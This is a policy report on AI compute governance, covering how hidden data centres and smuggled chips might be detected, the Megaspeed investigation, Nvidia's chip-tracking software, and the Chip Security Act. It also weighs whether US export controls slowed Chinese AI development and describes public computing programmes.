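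| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months |

The evidence for the ten-megawatt limit comes from a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But the limit will also become less useful as chips improve. At their rated power, B200s provide about 60% more TPP per watt than H100s, so a site below ten megawatts can hold more computing power than it used to.

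Electricity records have a similar problem. A steady ten-megawatt load stands out to a power company, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads of that size. A load of 0.1 megawatts is ordinary for a mid-sized business, and there are millions of such businesses.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds fall, because a hidden site becomes harder to distinguish from its neighbours as it gets smaller. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip individually however low the threshold is, and the few factories that make new chips are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

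By this argument, registering new chips is more urgent than searching for old ones. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors only have to find the hidden chips that existed when the agreement began. That hidden stock grows each year there is no registry.

### How many chips are diverted

American prosecutors dispute the claim Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Seventeen defendants in six investigations face charges over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to a government statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. In one case, from March 2026, prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb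 semiconductor smuggling* also mentions an indictment from November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. These are charges, and courts may not accept the prosecutors' figures.

Other estimates of the trade are similar. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, as Transformer reports. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with deals above $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

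A billion dollars would buy 32,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures. Smugglers presumably charge more, so the true number may be lower. Even 32,000 is less than 0.2% of the world's stock, which helps explain why many assessments that Ansari cites describe diversion as relatively small. But that many H100s in one cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three months. The controls can therefore work for nearly all chips and still let through enough for a frontier-scale run, if one buyer collected them.

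### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*.

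The United States added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026, so the company needs a licence for American exports and will probably not get one. The News' *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore is still investigating whether the company broke Singaporean law. Police there found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

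Two years of investigation, including a visit to Megaspeed, have not produced a public account of where all the company's chips are. A registry and regular location checks could have shown this much sooner. They would not have shown whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, which is the other suspicion about Megaspeed. Checking that would require customer records.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure rules

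The government of the country where a data centre is located can demand information that American officials can only request. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans to require disclosure of chip imports and power use by law. He also said that some tenants had brought chips into Malaysian data centres and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which draws on the news agencies Bernama and Reuters. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported only that the government was considering the law.

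The disclosure would cover only chips under American export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Johari told a Malaysian newspaper the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Many operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Some provide only the building, power and cooling, so they may not know who ultimately uses the computers inside. The government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. For now, it has the rules it adopted in July 2025 on the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips.

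Comparing imports with electricity use could reveal a site that had imported far more chips than it was running. But power use alone can't show how many chips are present. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or allow inspections. Without serial numbers, officials could not tell whether the chips in a building were the ones the operator had imported.

Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate with Washington because its data centres need American chips. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The scale of this investment also gives officials a reason not to examine a large investor too closely. Johari initially said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix,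 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Less than two weeks later, he said agencies were checking the company.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be.

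The customer installs an open-source program that sends data from the servers to Nvidia. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two newest generations, the program can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. It works on older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but without this confirmation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The system estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

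Fleet Intelligence shows that tracking can work at some scale with willing customers. But 100,000 chips are only about 1% of the world's stock, even if all of them are recent models. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during an audit. A dishonest owner might also switch the program off. The program's value therefore depends on how quickly Nvidia notices and whether it cuts off support or future sales.

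Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia already face extra checks under the new export rule. He said he would still adopt the tracking software if it helped those customers get chips. For legitimate buyers, the best argument for tracking may be that it could speed up licensing.

### The Chip Security Act

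Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip companies do more to detect diversion. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026. A release from the House committee on China said this version required location verification, but ZDNet Korea, citing Bloomberg, said it required neither tracking technology nor a remote off-switch and would accept some existing security practices. The approved version also let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules that would harm American competitiveness.

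By November the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Megaspeed affair had increased the pressure on Congress, especially after Jensen Huang resigned for 11 days over a relationship with Alice Huang. On 3 December an advocate of tighter controls estimated a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). That day the measures received the last approval they needed to be added to the final bill, but the Act is not yet law.

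As Eastland describes it, the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Because of the "or", a seller might comply by keeping better records and checking stock, even if its chips can't report their own location. Senator Warren has talked of tagging every exported chip, which suggests a stricter requirement.

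Nvidia's best-known objection, made in August 2025, is that remote "kill switches" and secret backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to licences that expire, because whoever controls the renewals could disable chips in hospitals and power companies as well as smuggled ones. Governments that import chips would also have to trust the country holding that power. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design for outside experts to examine and requiring several parties to approve any change. This would make secret abuse harder but could not guarantee that the design had no flaws.

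The objection is much weaker against a location check. The chip must respond to a message, but there need not be any way to turn it off, and a function that the law requires and the manufacturer documents is not secret. The check does reveal a customer's approximate location, which some customers would reasonably want to keep private.

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group also said that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking may be impossible. The concern about testing still has some merit, because a tool that works for cooperative cloud companies may fail when an owner wants to hide chips. A sensible law would start with existing software, fund independent tests against such an owner, and not require off-switches until much stronger evidence supported them.

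### Whistleblowers and dispersed computing

Whistleblowers can report violations that tracking technology does not detect. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give them between 10% and 30% of the fines BIS collects as a result of their information. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not punish staff for making one. The bill then went to the House.

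It follows a model that has worked in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants the same percentages and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. That paper also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Asylum would matter more for a treaty than for American companies, because a government that breaks a treaty will not fine itself to fund the rewards, and its citizens may risk prison for reporting the violation.

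*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a simulation to show that large training runs could be possible on dispersed hardware. It recommends a chip registry with location verification, surprise inspections, and whistleblower programmes that cover unauthorised training as well as smuggling. It rates the registry and the whistleblower programmes above the inspections. Whistleblower programmes can start without changing chips already in use, and dispersed training takes more staff than training in one place, so more people could report it.

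## Whether controlling who gets chips changes who can build advanced AI

Governments restrict access to chips, or pay for other people to use them, because they expect this to change who can develop advanced AI. The American controls on China are the biggest test of restriction. China has far less computing power than the United States, yet its developers release models only months behind the leading American ones. Public computing programmes test the effect of providing access, on a much smaller scale.

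### The H200s that never arrived

In 2026 the United States was willing to sell China many more chips than China received. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the January rule would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, which had requested more than 3.4 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The public knows this only because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in November, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast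 Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Nvidia shipped few H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of them, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

Beijing was partly responsible for China's low chip imports in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reported that it told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders, then limited purchases to "special circumstances". Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing sometimes allowed imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips. The low imports are therefore poor evidence of what American policy achieved. The approved chips would have added at least 880,000 H100-equivalents,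 about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year.

### What China has and what Huawei can make

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone was using at the time.

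Epoch AI notes that these estimates cover only chips physically in China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a rough estimate of nine million H100-equivalents available to rent. If Chinese customers had a tenth of them, they would have almost 50% more computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how much they use without something like know-your-customer checks.

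Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its TPP is about 8,000, down from 12,800 for the older 910C. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller because it now relies on SMIC to make them, whereas many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. SMIC's process is less mature, and a large die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it.

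At present, though, Huawei's output depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates where the memory for its 2026 chips will come from:

| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory instead of HBM, possibly from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
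| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six will use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls stopped the sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high, because *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from Tom's Hardware, reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

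The bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production has moved before. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's factories would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of the year. Huawei could then have made many more processors, but it did not have the memory for them.

### What computing costs in China

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with the Ascend 950DT, which it assumes costs about $20,000. For each dollar, the B300 does 3.4 times as many 4-bit operations per second, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth. The 950DT is therefore better value for generating long answers than for training.

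In 2022 Huawei was competitive on price. Its Ascend 910B was a third as fast as an H100 but cost a third as much, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Nvidia's B300 now does 5.4 times as many operations per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, if the 950DT cost $20,000 before Huawei raised its price by 60%. Huawei blamed the increase on component shortages, Inc. Russia reports. The controls may not be the only reason Huawei became less competitive, but a shortage of parts does raise prices.

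Chinese buyers also pay more for electricity per calculation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's software is less mature too, so customers probably get less of the hardware's potential speed.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Because the leading open models are mostly Chinese, this is often taken as China's distance from the United States, although it leaves out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap at four to seven months. Its estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the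 gap may differ in other fields.

A developer can be four months behind the leader despite a large shortage of compute. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match a leading model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, so a developer four months behind would need only about 25% to 40% as much compute as the leader had used. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and 40% of that is 1.8 × 10^26. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s, only about 5% of China's estimated stock, could do this in under two months.

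China therefore has enough chips for some very large training runs. The shortage may do more to limit how many experiments its developers can run and how many customers they can serve. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. A lack of chips could be one reason, but so could lower prices or weaker demand from Chinese businesses.

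### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. The way these developers use their chips largely supports their statements, although developers who are behind have a reason to blame their equipment.

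Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, although its total processing performance (TPP) is 81% of the H100's.

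DeepSeek has more use for Huawei's chips in running finished models than in training new ones. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and equals about 81,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP). If engineers could get 40% utilisation from such a cluster in training, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Software may therefore be as much of an obstacle to training on Ascend chips as their speed.

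### Why these figures do not show what the controls achieved

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how many chips China would have bought without them. No other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison. China's earlier purchases are little help either, because the first controls came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and demand for AI chips then grew enormously worldwide.

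Stockpiles delayed the effect of the controls, so the ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is only now beginning to reduce Chinese chip production. Smuggling and foreign rentals also gave Chinese developers more compute than American officials intended. A short gap between American and Chinese models would therefore not prove that chips matter little, since weak enforcement could also explain it.

Distillation also complicates the comparison, because even perfectly enforced chip controls would not stop a Chinese developer from training a model on an American model's outputs. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls.

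Tang and Tran expect that Chinese companies would rent less computing power abroad if they could buy plenty of H200s, and that tighter limits on renting could push them towards smuggling. If so, closing one route would reduce China's computing power by less than the amount that had been coming through it, and the effects of closing each route can't simply be added together.

The policy has also been inconsistent. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. CXMT is the main Chinese company trying to supply the HBM that Huawei lacks, so the decision not to blacklist it yet may matter more than many of the rules on finished chips.

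### The argument that the controls bought time

The best evidence for this view is in manufacturing, where the shortage is clearly linked to the controls. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. Huawei's first chip with a peak speed close to the B200's is due in late 2028, about four years after the B200 arrived.

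Opponents of the chip ban say that it gives the Chinese market to Huawei. The Institute for Progress replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, and that the Chinese government is likely to reserve some customers for Chinese suppliers whatever the US government does. China's response to the H200 offer supports the second point, and Tang and Tran found that the offer did not appear to be changing China's plans to replace American technology.

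How long the controls have delayed China depends on what one measures. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A delay of a few months is a modest result if the controls were meant to keep Chinese developers from building models with particular abilities. The controls look more successful if the purpose was to limit how widely China can use such models, since wide use requires many chips.

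### The argument that the controls sped up Chinese self-sufficiency

A ban on American chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market. Its share fell below 60% as Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei now claims to outsell Nvidia in China, though Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that Huawei gave no sales figures.

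These customers also help Huawei improve its products. When developers push a chip to its limits, they find faults in the software, and the manufacturer can fix them and design the next chip accordingly. Nvidia built much of its software advantage this way. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, but says that the process has barely started and that these developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

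Huawei is acting as if it expects to grow. It has brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times. CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 and is building more factories, Tom's Hardware reports, though much of that profit probably came from high memory prices.

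This argument wrongly treats the controls as a single policy. The ban on finished chips increases demand for Huawei's products, while the bans on HBM and lithography machines limit how many it can supply. Someone could reasonably oppose the first and support the others. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* carried a 2025 assessment by Bloomberg Economics, which saw both effects in Huawei's expansion plans. Bloomberg Economics found that Huawei had made real progress in getting around the controls, but that they still limited its manufacturing.

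If China became self-sufficient in chips, future controls would also have little force. Tang and Tran warn that every new condition on American chips may shorten the period in which China depends on them.

### What each argument predicts for 2027 and 2028

With the stockpile of foreign HBM running out, the next two years should provide better evidence than the last four. The two arguments lead to different expectations:

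| | If the controls bought time | If they sped up self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2027 | Stalls or falls for lack of HBM | Keeps growing as Chinese HBM replaces foreign supplies |
| Training in 2027 | Leading Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia | At least one trains a leading model on Ascend chips |
| Huawei's output in 2028 | Around 1% of Nvidia's | Well above 1% without smuggled memory |
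| Chinese models in 2028 | Further behind, or too expensive to offer widely | No further behind, and running mostly on Chinese chips |

Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, it will make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million. But half of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 use slower memory instead of HBM, and it could beat the forecast by making more of those, without China having solved its HBM problem. Smuggled HBM could also raise the total, but even if there were ten times as much of it as Chinese HBM, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

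Huawei could increase its output without catching up. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that rate continues, Huawei would need to produce more than six times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026 just to keep its share of the market.

The gap between models is a weaker test, because distillation could keep it short whichever argument is right. Both arguments could also be right at different times. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's forecast output for 2028, but enough for many frontier training runs. The controls would then have delayed China during the 2020s while encouraging it to build an industry that later controls could not easily restrict.

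### Public computing programmes

Governments can also pay for computing power for people who could not otherwise afford it. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, with computers and cloud credits from public agencies and companies. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with technical help for companies. India's government instead subsidised the rent of chips in private data centres, bringing the average price below a dollar an hour.

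For comparison, xAI's first Colossus cluster opened in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and the largest cluster is now much bigger. The sizes below are approximate. NAIRR's is from 2024 and the others are from 2025.

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Share of the first Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | 4,000–5,000 | 4–5% |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 5% |
| JUPITER in Germany, one of the EU's largest machines | 24,000 | 24% |
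| India's subsidised chips | Up to about 38,000 | Up to 38% |

India's figure is the least certain because it counts chips of several kinds, many of them weaker than an H100, in different data centres. The four entries total little more than 70,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The EU has other machines, but they would not change the comparison much.

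Public programmes also divide their chips among many users. If one team had all of Isambard-AI at 40% utilisation, it would need about 53 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and almost a year and a half to reach 10^26. On JUPITER, the same runs would take about 12 days and four months respectively. A European government could therefore train a fairly large model on public hardware, but only if no one else used the machine during training.

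### Who received access and what they did with it

Most of the programmes were meant to support researchers and small companies, not to create competitors to OpenAI. NAIRR has served hundreds of research and teaching projects, mainly at universities. Britain gives access to academics, small companies and the AI Security Institute. The EU's AI factories are meant especially for start-ups and other small businesses, which can apply for free computing time.

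Two companies offer some evidence that public computing can help new developers. Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, when it released its first model in 2023. A year later it was training models that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^25 FLOP. In India, the government gave the start-up Sarvam AI access to 4,096 H100s for six months, and in early 2026 Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, although a developer also needs chips for experiments and smaller models.

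Both companies also had private investors, so they might have built their models without public help. Neither has caught up with the leading American developers. Their experience suggests that a few thousand chips can help a capable team get started, but that staying near the frontier takes far more money and hardware.

The programmes mostly publish counts of projects, users and chip-hours, which measure demand but not what the recipients would have done without access. The effect of access is easier to estimate than the effect of export controls, because agencies turn some applicants away. They could compare teams that narrowly won access with teams that narrowly missed it, and see which went on to publish research, release models or raise money. None of the four programmes appears to have published such a comparison.

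Governments are planning larger programmes. Britain plans to expand its AI Research Resource 20-fold between 2025 and 2030. But if worldwide sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be almost 100 times higher after five years, and Britain's public researchers will have a smaller share than they started with. The EU wants to build "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One of these would be more powerful than the first Colossus, but it would open several years later, when the largest private clusters will probably be many times bigger.
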